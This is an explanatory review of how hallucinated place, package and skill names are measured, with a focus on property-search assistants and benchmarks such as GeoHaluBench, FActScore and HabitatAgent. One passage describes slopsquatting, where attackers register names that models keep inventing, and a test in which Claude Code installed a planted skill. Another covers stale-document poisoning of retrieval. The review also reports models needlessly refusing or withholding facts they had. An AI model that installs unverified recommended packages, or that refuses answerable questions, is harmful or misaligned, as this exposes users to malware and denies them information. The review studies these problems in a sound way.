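These factual questions all have true answers, so they don't show what a model would do with the Millbrook Quarter. Anthropic's separate test of false premises is more relevant. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's results, Claude Mythos Preview rejected 80.0% of the false premises, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 76.0% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 56.7%. The summary gives no separate figure for premises that contain a fictional name.

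## How invented names in an assistant's own answers are found

REAL can miss invented names that the assistant itself introduces. To find those, a tester has to spot each name in the answer, choose a register to search and decide what it means if the search finds nothing. Some researchers avoid the problem by having models pick real places from a list. Others extract the names from free-form answers and look them up, or break each answer into claims and check each one.

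### Picking the real place from a list

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) introduced a multiple-choice benchmark called GeoHaluBench in *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They built a knowledge graph, which is a database of things and the links between them, such as a shop being in a certain complex or two roads crossing. The data came from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, and Foursquare's open catalogue of places. Software turned the graph's records into 2,100 questions per city. The published scores imply that 600 of Beijing's questions are about whether a place exists, 1,250 about links between places and 250 about attributes, such as an address or a road's length.

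One question offers Silver Spoon Cafe, Haidian Library and "None of the other options" as possible points of interest in Beijing. The library is real, but a language model made up the café, and Wang and colleagues checked that its name was not in their graph. They count choosing the café as fabrication and choosing "none", which overlooks the library, as omission. They sort errors about links in the same way and call a wrong attribute "confusion".

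Wang and colleagues count 20 models, although their Beijing results list 19 and a random guesser. They also ran a version with a fourth kind of answer, "Cannot Determine". The table gives scores on the existence questions, and its right-hand column averages detailed scores that appear to come from the second version.

| Model | Right (%) | Right with "Cannot Determine" offered (%) |
|---|---|---|
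| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.7 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.7 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 44.0 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.8 | 40.5 |
| Random choice | 41.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o | 40.8 | 31.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 28.7 | 6.7 |

GPT-4o got 245 of the 600 questions right and the random guesser got 246. The guesser scored above one in three, presumably because some questions had only two options. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, got only 286. Without a map, these models knew too little about ordinary places in Beijing to do much better than guessing.

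A model can score near chance without accepting half the fictional places as real, because omissions also count as errors. Wang and colleagues found a higher ratio of omissions to fabrications than they expected, and concluded that missing knowledge was the main cause of error. A model that recognises neither the café nor the library can sensibly choose "none", and the benchmark marks it wrong. In conversation, the same caution would prevent inventions. But a renter who asks for a nearby library doesn't offer "none" as an option, so a model with the same gap might supply a name instead. The benchmark's ratio of omissions to fabrications therefore can't be applied to free answers.

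Adding the option "Cannot Determine" changed the ranking mainly by penalising models that used it. Mistral Small's score fell sharply, while Qwen2.5 0.5B, the smallest model in the test, scored highest on the existence questions because it kept answering. This benchmark rewards guessing, as do most of those that Kalai and colleagues examined.

The detailed scores also differ by type of place. With the extra option, Gemini 2.0 Flash got 64% of the questions about roads right but only 17% of those about points of interest, which include cafés and libraries. Llama 3.3 70B got 59.8% of the existence questions right in Kabul, 57.7% in New York and 39.3% in Beijing, although Wang and colleagues conclude that models know less about under-represented cities. Perhaps Kabul's map shows mostly prominent places. The model did worse in Kabul than in New York on questions about links between places, scoring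 36.3% against 44.7%.

### Training a model on the map

Wang and colleagues then used their graph to train Llama 3.1 8B on true and false statements about places. Their method, DynamicKTO, adapts an existing one called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes true statements more probable and false ones less so. Training tries to increase these values:

> true statement: λσ(β(r − z))
>
> false statement: λσ(β(z − r))

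Here r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the statement has become since training began, z measures how far the whole model has drifted, λ is a weight and σ is an S-shaped curve. With a small β, the model has to change a lot before the curve levels off and further change brings little reward. Ordinary KTO uses one β throughout. DynamicKTO sets β to 0.1 for statements about existence, 0.3 for links and 0.5 for attributes, so it pushes the model hardest on existence, where the original model was worst at telling true from false.

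DynamicKTO raised accuracy on the existence questions, with "Cannot Determine" available, from 40.50% to 57.17%. The best result with ordinary KTO was 43.33%. But DynamicKTO also lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, from 69.17 to 63.84, while ordinary KTO lowered it by only 0.18 points. This drop is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' claim that DynamicKTO is as safe as existing methods.

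The gain may also be partly specific to the test. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the fictional names for both the training statements and the benchmark, so the trained model may have learned to recognize names invented by the 405B model. A second model, Qwen2.5 7B, improved only from 25.33% to 29.67%. Because the tester supplies every name in a multiple-choice question, neither result measures how often a model invents names in its own answers.

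### Looking up every name

Software provides the clearest examples of lookup. Programmers build on packages, ready-made code that they install by name from public registers, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A package name is either in the register or not, whereas a neighbourhood name can rarely be checked so definitively.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models almost 40,000 programming questions each in April 2026. A program extracted the package names from their answers and looked them up. Between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of package mentions were invented. An earlier study of models from 2023 and 2024 found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so the leading models have improved little on the commercial average. The one open model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.80%, within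 the commercial models' range.

GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented names per mention. Its rate per answer was the lowest, at 2.15%, because it gave no usable code for nearly a third of the questions. A property website could get the same contrast depending on whether it counts invented names as a share of all names or of all conversations.

Churilov's first versions used lists of packages from 2025. In November 2026 he replaced them with checks against the live registers. He counted a name as absent only if two lookup methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He also compared dates, because a package created after the model named it was still an invention at the time.

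The new checks lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Claude Haiku 4.5's count of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098, for these reasons:

| Reason for removing a mention | Number |
|---|---|
| The code correctly used a real package's other name | 189 |
| The package already existed when the model named it | 51 |
| The register would not accept such a name | 44 |
| Uncertain, or a variant spelling of a real name | 12 |

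Python code often refers to a package by a different name from the one used to install it, just as residents may use a name for a district that appears on no official map. These alternative names caused far more false alarms than the age of the lists. If the same is true of property, a tester would gain more from collecting nicknames than from updating the map every week, except perhaps in a city with a lot of construction.

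### When the same invention comes back

All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names. This is a security problem because anyone can register an unclaimed name, put malicious code behind it and wait for a model to recommend it, which programmers call slopsquatting. Within about six months, people had registered real packages under 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages carried malware. The list of 104 names had accidentally been public during that time, but people registered those names no more often than the others. With so few registrations, the comparison could have detected only a large effect.

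Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, found more invented names when they asked for agent skills, small sets of instructions that teach an AI agent a task. They put 15,000 requests to 12 combinations of model and software. To check a name, they ignored differences in capitals and punctuation, searched an index of public skill registers, and then searched the code-sharing site GitHub if the name was not in the index. Between 6.5% and 62.0% of the distinct names were invented.

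Those rates are not directly comparable with Churilov's, because Yuan and colleagues counted each name once, however often a model repeated it. If a model recommends one real skill 100 times and ten invented skills once each, the invented skills make up 91% of the different names it gives but only 9% of its recommendations.

On average, 43.1% of names were invented when the requests came from online forums, compared with 29.4% when Yuan and colleagues wrote the requests from descriptions of real skills. Many of the forum requests had no matching skill, so the right answer was that none existed. An assistant is in the same position when a renter asks for the nearest primary school in a suburb without one.

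Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated invented names the most. When it invented a skill for a request, its most common invention appeared in an average of 7.8 out of ten runs, and 50 names made up 96% of its invented recommendations. Yuan and colleagues published a harmless skill under a name that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, kept inventing. The agent recommended the name again and, when they told it to install the skill, found and installed the one they had published.

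A fraudster could set up a website for a letting agency or apartment building that assistants keep inventing. A later check by web search might then find the site and wrongly count the name as real.

Web search was a poor check on skill names. Most of the models could search and were told to, but a search for "text-editor-tool" finds pages about text editors without showing that a skill has that name. A search for an invented Alder Park Primary School could likewise bring up other schools near Alder Park. Asking the models to check the names worked no better. They rejected about nine in ten of both the real and the invented names, and their average accuracy across the two groups was 51%, when guessing would give 50%.

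### Restaurants as a stand-in for neighbourhood places

The test most relevant to property checked restaurant names. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) asked five models to recommend ten restaurants near each of 304 neighbourhoods in five American cities, repeating the request for 320 imaginary customers. On average, 31.1% of the distinct names matched no local venue. The rate was 24.3% for GPT-6 Luna and 23.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, both lower than for earlier models from the same companies.

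Chen and colleagues matched names by meaning as well as spelling, requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and also required the venue to be nearby. The location rule stops an invented restaurant from matching a real one across the city, but it also counts a real restaurant in the wrong part of town as a hallucination. The 31.1% therefore includes relation errors as well as invented entities.

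Chen and colleagues' main database dated from 2024, so some unmatched restaurants may have opened later. They added listings from 2026 and found a correlation of 0.986 between neighbourhoods' rates of unmatched names before and after. The worst neighbourhoods were still the worst, but the rates themselves could still have changed. The correlation would have been perfect even if the new listings had removed a tenth of the unmatched names in every neighbourhood.

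Unmatched names were more common in neighbourhoods with fewer recorded restaurant visits and fewer online reviews, as one would expect if models guess when their training text says little about a place. Giving GPT-6 Luna web search significantly reduced its rate of unmatched names in only two of the five cities. When Chen and colleagues gave the models 100 real restaurants and told them to choose from those, the rate fell to almost zero. This works when a complete list of acceptable answers fits in the prompt, and such a list is easier to provide for flats to let than for everything a renter might ask about an area.

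### One neighbourhood answer, name by name

Suppose a renter asks what it's like to live in Cooper House, and an assistant replies:

> Cooper House is in Northgate, ten minutes' walk from St Anne's Primary. There's a popular Saturday market on Corn Street, and Fenwick Yard, a new development with its own gym, has just opened. For green space, residents use the Rec or Mallow Park.

A program extracts seven names and searches for each in last year's map data and the official lists of schools and parks. It finds exact matches for two, and a person then investigates the other five.

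| Name | Exact match | What a wider search finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper House | Yes | Not needed | Real |
| Corn Street | Yes | Not needed | Real |
| St Anne's Primary | No | St Anne's Church of England Primary School, in the school directory | Real, with a shortened name |
| Northgate | No | Local newspapers use the name; the council's name is Castle Ward | Real, but unofficial |
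| Fenwick Yard | No | Planning records list the site under its street address | Real, but newer than the map |
| The Rec | No | Residents use this nickname for two different recreation grounds | Unresolved |
| Mallow Park | No | Nothing in the parks list, current maps or local news | Invented, as far as anyone can tell |

Exact matching makes five of the answer's seven names (71%) look invented. After the wider search, one name (14%) looks invented, or two (29%) if the tester also counts the unresolved nickname.

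Looser automatic matching would save some of the work. It could recognise the shortened school name, but it might also match Mallow Park to a real Marlow Park in the next town. *Structured Maps for Landmark-Based Route Instructions with LLMs* (2026) describes linking landmarks near restaurants to OpenStreetMap. The researchers still had to inspect the matches by hand because people abbreviate landmark names or write them differently.

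The annotator instructions for *VIR-Bench* (2025), a test of whether models can reconstruct trips from travel videos, allow for rural shops missing from Google Maps and accept closed venues that still have an entry. Checking names against such a map could therefore reject a shop that exists or accept one that has closed.

The Saturday market has no name of its own, so the program never looks it up, even if no such market exists.

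### Checking claims as well as names

Suppose also that the school is thirty-five minutes away, the market closed last year and Fenwick Yard has no gym. The names are all real, so a name lookup finds nothing wrong. *Comprehending Spatio-temporal Data via Cinematic Storytelling using Large Language Models* (2025) gives a real example. Researchers gave a model the coordinates of a taxi trip and asked for a story about the route. The model named real places, but most had little to do with the route.

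To catch such errors, a checker has to test what the answer claims about each place. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed the approach that many later checkers follow. They split model-written biographies into short statements, each containing one piece of information, and checked each statement against Wikipedia:

> score for an answer = supported statements / all statements

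Min and colleagues then averaged the scores over the answers in which the model had not abstained. ChatGPT scored 58.3% at the time. Its answers contained about 35 statements on average. Min and colleagues didn't grade whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported statements.

The answer about Cooper House might split into eight statements. Two are supported: the building is in Northgate, and Fenwick Yard has just opened. Four are false: those about the walk to school, the market, the gym and Mallow Park. The statement about the Rec is unresolved, and "popular" is a matter of opinion. The answer scores 2/8, or 25%, although only one of its seven names was invented.

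Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind their score, and all three can fail for property facts. They assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a statement, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a market is popular. They give every statement equal weight, although a false pet policy could harm a tenant more than an invented park. They also assume that the source doesn't contradict itself, but a landlord's listing and a city map may place a building in different districts.

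Later methods address some of these problems. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes SAFE, a 2024 method that rewrote vague statements and discarded irrelevant ones before checking the rest. VeriScore's developers objected that SAFE also discarded statements worth checking. Their own method extracts only verifiable statements, so it would drop "popular" and score the answer 2/7, or 29%.

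Some methods have a separate verdict for inconclusive evidence, which would suit an unresolved nickname like "the Rec". *DeepFact* (2026) compared several checkers and merged "inconclusive" with "contradictory" for the final score. That may be reasonable for that purpose, but a property website would want to keep the two verdicts separate, because it would need to ask the renter about an unresolved nickname but correct an invented park.

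FActScore also doesn't measure omissions, so an assistant could score 100% by saying only that Cooper House is in Northgate. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), which tests answers to citizens' questions, also measures how many of the expected facts an answer includes. To do the same for property, someone would first have to decide which facts a good answer about a neighbourhood should include.

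### How reliable the checkers are

Automated checkers also make mistakes. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had Claude 4 Sonnet extract names, dates and citations from answers and check them by web search. To test this method, they planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the details they had left unchanged.

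That false-alarm rate would be a problem when inventions are rare. If 50 of 1,000 names were invented, a checker with the same error rates would catch about 40 of them but also flag about 150 real names. A website that automatically deleted every flagged name could therefore remove more real places than false ones, although place names might be easier or harder to check than the details in Obeso and colleagues' test. Checking names against official registers first would leave fewer for the model to judge.

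Evidence from law suggests that checking only whether names exist would miss most errors in some subjects. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) had lawyers check 900 answers that models available in late 2024 gave about the law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Only 0.5% cited a law that didn't exist, but 54% contained some error, such as a wrong section number or a false summary. The error rate was highest for housing, at 65%. Every answer that cited New South Wales's Residential Tenancies Act was wrong in some way, although the Act is real and easy to find in a register.

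Names of laws are much better documented than names of playgrounds, so assistants may invent a larger share of playgrounds. But the legal results are a warning against treating a low rate of invented names as evidence that the rest of an answer is sound. The methods catch different errors:

| Error | Multiple choice | Name lookup | Claim-by-claim checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a fictional name | Tests whether the model recognises real names, but not how it replies to a customer | Finds the name if the answer repeats it | Finds claims about the place if the source is complete enough |
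| Introducing an invented name | Cannot test it, because the tester supplies the names | Finds it if the register is complete and the matching is sound | Finds it, but counts it with other unsupported claims |
| Attribute error | Tests only the attributes in the questions | Misses it | Finds it if the source records the attribute |
| Relation error | Tests only the links in the questions | Misses it unless the lookup also checks location | Finds it if the source includes locations or routes |

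Claim-by-claim checking covers the most, but it is slow and expensive. Obeso and colleagues note that a single sentence can produce tens of claims, each needing several searches, which makes the method impractical while a customer waits. They trained small detectors that use a model's internal activity to flag doubtful names as it writes. For Llama 3.3 70B, the best detector had a 90% chance of rating a randomly chosen hallucinated detail as more doubtful than a genuine one, compared with 71% for a method based on how much the model's answers varied.

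A detector trained on one model could also detect hallucinations in text written by another model. A portal that uses a closed model might therefore run that model's answers through an open one and look up only the names the detector flags. Obeso and colleagues trained their detectors on general, biographical and legal questions, so someone would still have to test them on answers about neighbourhoods.

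## Whether assistants connected to property data still invent facts

An assistant connected to property data can check an answer against the records it has just fetched, before the customer reads it. Several teams have built property assistants that work this way and tested their accuracy. Their results suggest that good records and a final check prevent many errors, but it is less clear how many invented places they prevent, because none of the teams counted them.

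### From the request to the answer

A renter might ask an assistant for a quiet two-bedroom flat in the Millbrook Quarter that costs under $2,400 a month and takes large dogs. The software first has to turn her sentence into a search. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (Ntimane, Cunha and colleagues, 2026) describes how Concierge, the assistant of the Latin American property marketplace QuintoAndar, does this. A language model identifies the search filters the customer mentioned, such as price or number of bedrooms, then fills in a value for each. It can use only filters from a fixed list.

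The renter's budget and number of bedrooms fit such filters easily. "Quiet" probably doesn't, so Concierge would put it in a written summary of what she wants. The Millbrook Quarter doesn't exist, so it should cause a problem. If the software accepts only districts from a list of real ones, it could stop and ask her what she meant, but if it passes the name on as ordinary text, it may return flats somewhere else.

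The assistant then fetches records. A filter search returns only homes that match, and sometimes none. A similarity search turns the request and each listing into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the listings closest to the request. It handles loose wording well, but some listing is always the closest, so it can return results even when nothing suits the renter.

A model then reads the request and the records together and writes the reply. To recommend homes, Concierge instead has the model score each home that the search found, then shows the customer the top five. Because the model only sorts real listings, it can't invent a home, but it might give a flat a high score for quietness when the listing doesn't mention noise. In a live test, this sorting increased clicks by 5.3% and scheduled visits by 4.8%. Those gains suggest that customers liked the choices, but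 they don't measure accuracy.

Finally, the software can compare the names and figures in the draft with the records. If something doesn't match, it can correct the draft, search again or refuse to answer.

### How HabitatAgent checks and repairs its answers

HabitatAgent, the Beijing housing adviser that Yang and colleagues built, is the most fully described system with this last step. It searches 5,000 listings and a graph that links homes to districts, schools and public transport. A program called a router selects the type of search for each question. Simple questions go to a similarity search. For questions with several conditions, or with words such as "near", the similarity search collects 100 candidates and a graph query removes those that break the conditions. The model then writes an answer that cites the records behind its main claims.

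The system scores the answer before the customer sees it, and the answer needs at least 0.85 for facts and 0.90 for names to pass. Yang and colleagues don't explain how they calculate the scores. If the score for names is the share of names that the records support, one unsupported name is enough to fail an answer with nine names but not one with ten. A long description of a neighbourhood could then include an invented park and still pass.

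An answer that fails gets one of three repairs. The right-hand column lists possible side effects, which Yang and colleagues did not test.

| Failure | Repair | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| The answer names something the retrieved records don't support | Search again for that name | The search returns a real place with a similar name |
| No home meets all the conditions | Relax the least important search threshold by a tenth and try again | The customer gets a home that misses something she asked for |
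| A figure or other detail contradicts the records | Correct that detail without rewriting the rest | The record itself is wrong |

The repair for an unsupported name is to search again, which makes sense for a real housing estate whose listing the first search missed. But if the model has invented Harrow Gardens, the second search should find nothing, and Yang and colleagues don't explain whether the assistant then deletes the name, warns the customer or gives up.

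The graph is also small for a city the size of Beijing. It has 6,016 entries, so if each listing has its own entry, only about 1,000 are left for districts, schools and transport. Yang and colleagues don't list parks among its contents. A strict check would therefore block mentions of invented parks, but it might also block mentions of real ones.

### What HabitatAgent's 95% measures

Yang and colleagues tested HabitatAgent on 100 real consultations from a Beijing housing platform, with three questions in each. Trained annotators marked an answer correct if it met all the customer's conditions, agreed with the retrieved records and named the right entities. The systems in the table used the same underlying model.

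| System | Correct answers (%) | Faithfulness score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity search with a second sorting step | 75 | 82 |
| Finds errors, then rewrites the whole answer | 78 | 85 |
| Refuses when its rules detect an error | 80 | 86 |
| Uses the graph for every question | 82 | 88 |
| HabitatAgent | 95 | 96 |

The faithfulness score is a standard measure called RAGAS. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a study of questions that records only partly answer, describes it as the share of an answer's statements that the records support. By that definition, about 4% of HabitatAgent's statements lacked support, compared with 18% for the simplest system in the table. This is the trial's closest measure of how often the systems invent facts. But an unsupported statement could be a wrong price, a guess about noise or a true fact that the search didn't fetch, so the share of invented places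 is unknown.

To see what each part contributed, Yang and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Part removed | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| The rule that only checked answers update the memory of a customer | 88 |
| Targeted repairs | 87 |
| Checks on facts and names | 85 |
| The router | 75 |

The checks matter, but less than the router. Without the router, the system did no better than the simple search, even though it still had the memory, checks and repairs that the simple search lacked. This suggests that checking can do little to improve an answer based on the wrong records.

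Removing the router must have made HabitatAgent get some simple questions wrong, although Yang and colleagues attribute the router's effect to complex ones. Without it, correct answers fell from 285 to 225 out of 300. Only 60 of the questions were complex, and HabitatAgent had answered 57 of those correctly with the router, so they can't account for the whole drop.

The simple system's results on the 60 complex questions are stranger. It reportedly answered 62% of them correctly, or about 37, but only 8% of the homes in its top five recommendations met all of the customer's firm conditions. That is 24 of 300 homes. Even if each of the 24 was recommended for a different question, at most 24 questions, or 40%, had a suitable home among the recommendations. Under the stated rule, an answer that broke a condition should have counted as wrong.

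Yang and colleagues do not discuss the gap. Some correct answers may have recommended no home, because the customer asked about a policy or the assistant said that nothing matched. The annotators might also have judged the written answers more leniently than the lists of homes. If only 24 of the complex answers were correct, the simple system's overall score would fall from 75% to about 71%, and HabitatAgent's lead would grow. But the annotators would then have passed about 13 answers that broke a customer's conditions, and the same lenience could have raised HabitatAgent's score too.

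The 95% also depends on what counts as a fact. Annotators compared each answer with the retrieved records, so an answer that repeated an outdated price from those records could count as correct. The data are private and the lead author's firm sells the product, so an independent test would be useful.

### When the assistant falls back on its own knowledge

Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used many more real questions in *PropGenie*. They took 6,398 from the logs of an assistant run by their company, Yep AI in Melbourne. Eight programs in the assistant share tasks from finding homes to calculating tax. The researchers had GPT-5 grade the answers from 1 to 5 for relevance, informativeness and correctness.

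Property searches scored 4.15 for correctness and questions about new developments scored 4.59. Stamp duty and land tax questions scored lower, at 3.50 and 3.31, even though the assistant runs code to calculate both taxes. These averages give little indication of how often the assistant invents facts, because four perfect answers and one completely wrong one average 4.2, and so can a set of answers that mostly contain small errors.

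Shen and colleagues define correctness to include the absence of hallucinations, but their grading instructions for GPT-5 don't mention invented facts. The researchers gave GPT-5 reference material for questions about taxes and new developments, but they mention none for property searches. Without the listings, GPT-5 would have had trouble distinguishing real houses from plausible invented ones.

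More than a third of the questions (2,324) were general conversation, such as how living in Sydney differs from living in Melbourne. PropGenie answers these from the model's own knowledge. The program that does this also takes over when the others can't produce a valid answer, so an assistant whose answers are grounded in records for most tasks can give ungrounded ones when the records don't contain the answer. GPT-5 graded the general answers 4.37 for correctness, higher than the property searches. The model's knowledge may be accurate, or errors may be hard to find in a loose description of city life.

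Five property experts also ranked answers to 500 of the questions without knowing which system had written each answer. They usually preferred PropGenie to OpenAI's o3-mini-high for finding homes and for calculations, but not for general conversation. Rankings like these can penalise a system for declining to answer. When a customer asked the price of a particular flat in the Yarra Bend development, PropGenie gave $605,000, while o3-mini-high and Madison, a property chatbot, both replied that they couldn't find it. PropGenie can read developers' brochures, and its answer is more useful if the price is correct. But the other two were right to decline without a record of the price.

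### Wrong answers from the right data

*ReCoQA* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 29,270 questions about homes and nearby facilities in eight Chinese cities. Each comes with the correct database search, any map request it needs and the final answer, so it is easier to see where an assistant goes wrong. In one question, the assistant has to find the nearest shopping centre within two kilometres of Shidai Meiju, an estate in Guangzhou. It must look up the estate's coordinates, search the map for shopping centres around that point and name the closest, Xinxin Shopping Mall.

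Zhang and colleagues tested four open models, first with one agent doing everything and then with separate agents for planning, database searches and maps. Both versions could use the same data. An answer counted as right only if it matched the correct one exactly.

| Type of question | One agent (% right) | Separate agents (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Database only | 77 | 85 |
| Database and map | 61 | 77 |
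| Several steps of reasoning | 36 | 65 |
| All questions | 53 | 73 |

The best model scored 83% with separate agents. On 100 real questions that property professionals helped collect, all four models scored 70% or 71%. Even when Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct reading of each question, database search and map request, the models averaged only 89%, so roughly one answer in nine was still wrong.

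The published examples of errors include some outright inventions, all of them numbers. One assistant, asked for the driving distances from a Nanjing estate to three commercial buildings, answered 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8, when the correct figures were 6.49, 8.09 and 8.61. In another case, it gave the right three distances but matched two of them to the wrong shopping centres. When asked which of three places was closest on foot, it gave three numbers and didn't name a place.

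Several other replies made the opposite error, claiming that information was unavailable when it was in the database. Zhang and colleagues describe some of these as fabricated answers, but a renter would experience them as unnecessary refusals. In one real question, a customer asked how many estates near a plaza in Suzhou had second-hand homes for sale at up to 15,000 yuan per square metre. The assistant searched for "second-hand", but the database used the label "second-hand property". The search ran normally and found nothing, so the assistant answered zero. The correct number was 27, but comparing the answer with the search result would not have caught the error.

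None of these examples contains an invented place name, which is mildly encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues published only a handful of errors and didn't count them by type. They also built the questions around places in their database and removed any question whose search returned no results. An assistant is probably most likely to invent a school when there isn't one nearby, and ReCoQA doesn't test that situation.

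### Listing descriptions by software and by people

AI Realtor, a research system that writes listing descriptions, can be compared with human agents. Its developers gave a language model each home's details and had it write a description. They then used GPT-4o to extract the price, floor area, and number of bedrooms and bathrooms from the description and compare them with the listing. The score was the percentage of the mentioned details that were accurate.

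AI Realtor's descriptions were mostly faithful on these details, more so than human realtors' descriptions. Part of the difference came from loose wording, as when one realtor called a home of 1,828 square feet "nearly 2,000" with the exact figure beside it. The developers accept that this may not count as hallucination. When people repeated the check, they ranked the writers in much the same order on prices, sizes and rooms, but not on looser details such as the address.

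A model trained further on realtors' descriptions also made more errors than AI Realtor. The developers think the extra training made it less likely to copy details from the listing. A portal might therefore make its assistant less accurate by training it on old advertisements to sound like an agent.

The check would probably miss an invented park, because it covered only a few details of the home. AI Realtor also gives the writer some selling points it predicts from the rest of the record, which can include nearby parks and schools. Those predictions matched what human-written descriptions mentioned about 69% of the time. The developers mainly use them to decide what to emphasise, but a predicted selling point could become a claim that no record supports.

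### Old records and misread ones

Outdated records can pass on old rents, and research outside property shows that they can also make a model wrong about things it would otherwise get right. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested models on 317 facts that had changed in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. An outdated document turned 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's from right to wrong. When the models were instructed to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. *HoH* (2025) similarly found that retrieving only outdated passages was worse than retrieving nothing relevant.

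The instruction to follow the document creates a dilemma for property websites, because telling an assistant to stick to the listings is also the obvious way to stop it inventing things. With rents, an old listing rarely overrides more accurate information, because a model is unlikely to have the current rent for a particular flat, so the old figure goes uncorrected. An old map, however, could override correct information. The assistant might recommend a school that has closed, and checking the name against the same map would not catch the error.

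In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, adding dates to the documents helped only a little, but the larger models did almost perfectly if the text stated when the old information stopped applying. For a landlord, "this rent applied until 30 June" is therefore probably safer than "posted in March".

An assistant can misread up-to-date records. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) includes an answer that merged facts about two defendants and another that added two figures incorrectly. A property assistant that reads records for five similar flats at once could similarly attribute one flat's pet policy to another, even if every name in its answer were real.

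### Questions the records don't answer

Assistants are most likely to invent facts when the renter asks about something missing from the records. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* cites earlier research in which models often answered even when the supplied text was insufficient. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which tested models in Japanese and English, also found that many filled gaps with plausible but unsupported material. Most models abstained when a passage was visibly incomplete, but they often hallucinated when an ambiguous question seemed answerable from general knowledge. "Is there a primary school nearby?" is therefore a risky question, since most suburbs have one.

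A strict instruction can stop a model from answering when the supplied text doesn't contain the answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) told a model to answer only from the supplied text, then gave it true but irrelevant passages. The model abstained in all 147 runs. However, it also withheld facts it knew. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered correctly with no documents but said it had too little information when the search had fetched the wrong ones. Overall, the model was about six percentage points more accurate without documents than with the ones its search normally found.

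The operator of a property website might accept that drawback, since a renter can look up a famous park herself. But irrelevant passages are an easy case. A listing for the right building that doesn't mention schools looks much more like an answer to a question about schools. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* cites another study in which telling models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. Many property questions also need a mixed reply. If a renter asks about the rent and the noise, and the listing gives only the rent, the assistant should state the rent and abstain on the noise, but most tests grade the reply as a whole.

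Records can also change how an assistant declines to answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models on questions that the documents available to them couldn't answer. Without a search, 32.4% of the responses rejected something the question took for granted. With a single search, only 13.8% did, and most model families mainly replied that they didn't know. That reply was often an improvement, because the answers existed in later web pages. But if a renter asks about the Millbrook Quarter, "I have no information about schools there" invents nothing and still leaves the renter thinking the district exists.

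### What the trials establish about invention

| Trial | How it judged answers | What would happen to an invented park |
|---|---|---|
| HabitatAgent | Annotators compared them with the customer's conditions and the retrieved records | The answer should count as wrong, along with answers that had other errors |
| PropGenie | GPT-5 graded correctness from 1 to 5 | It would lower the grade if GPT-5 noticed it |
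| ReCoQA | Software compared them with one correct answer | The answer would count as wrong, with no separate total for inventions |
| AI Realtor | GPT-4o and people compared a few details with the listing | It would probably go unnoticed |

The evidence that connecting assistants to property data reduces invention is strongest for the homes themselves. When software fetches real listings and the model only chooses among them, the model has little opportunity to invent a flat. The most direct support comes from Chen and colleagues' study of restaurants, in which models almost stopped giving names that matched no local venue once they had to choose from 100 real ones. RentCafe's promise that its assistant never makes up a property is therefore believable if the assistant works this way.

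The case that grounding reduces invented facts about a property's surroundings is mostly an inference from how these systems work. HabitatAgent had schools and transport in its graph and checked names before replying, so it should invent fewer of them than an assistant with listings alone. But neither Yang and colleagues nor the other three teams report a test in which the customer's question names a fictional district. ReCoQA also gives a reason to check more than names. Its assistants had a database and a map, and the inventions in its published errors are distances, which a renter is less likely to question than a park she can't find.

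## What a test score says about a live service

The share of customers a model would mislead on a property website depends largely on how often they mention places that don't exist. GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of about 41% in REAL, but the same model, behaving the same way, could mislead under 2% of a website's customers.

### The mix of questions

REAL's overall rate combines two errors:

> overall rate = (share of questions with a fictional name × rate of accepting fictional names) + (share with real names × rate of denying real names)

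Zhu and Han use equal shares of fictional and real names. The August 2024 GPT-4o's rate was 81.93% for fictional names and zero for real ones, which averages to 40.97% (the paper prints 40.96%). If we assume that only 2% of customers' questions contain a fictional name, the same model's rate is 0.02 × 81.93%, or 1.64%. A service for people moving from abroad would probably get more fictional names than one for people moving across town.

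The mix can also change which model looks best:

| Model | Overall rate, half fictional names (%) | Overall rate, 2% fictional names (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Beike internal model V1 | 30.76 | 1.82 |
| Qwen2 72B | 36.47 | 1.68 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 36.74 | 2.93 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 40.97 | 1.64 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 45.16 | 7.16 |

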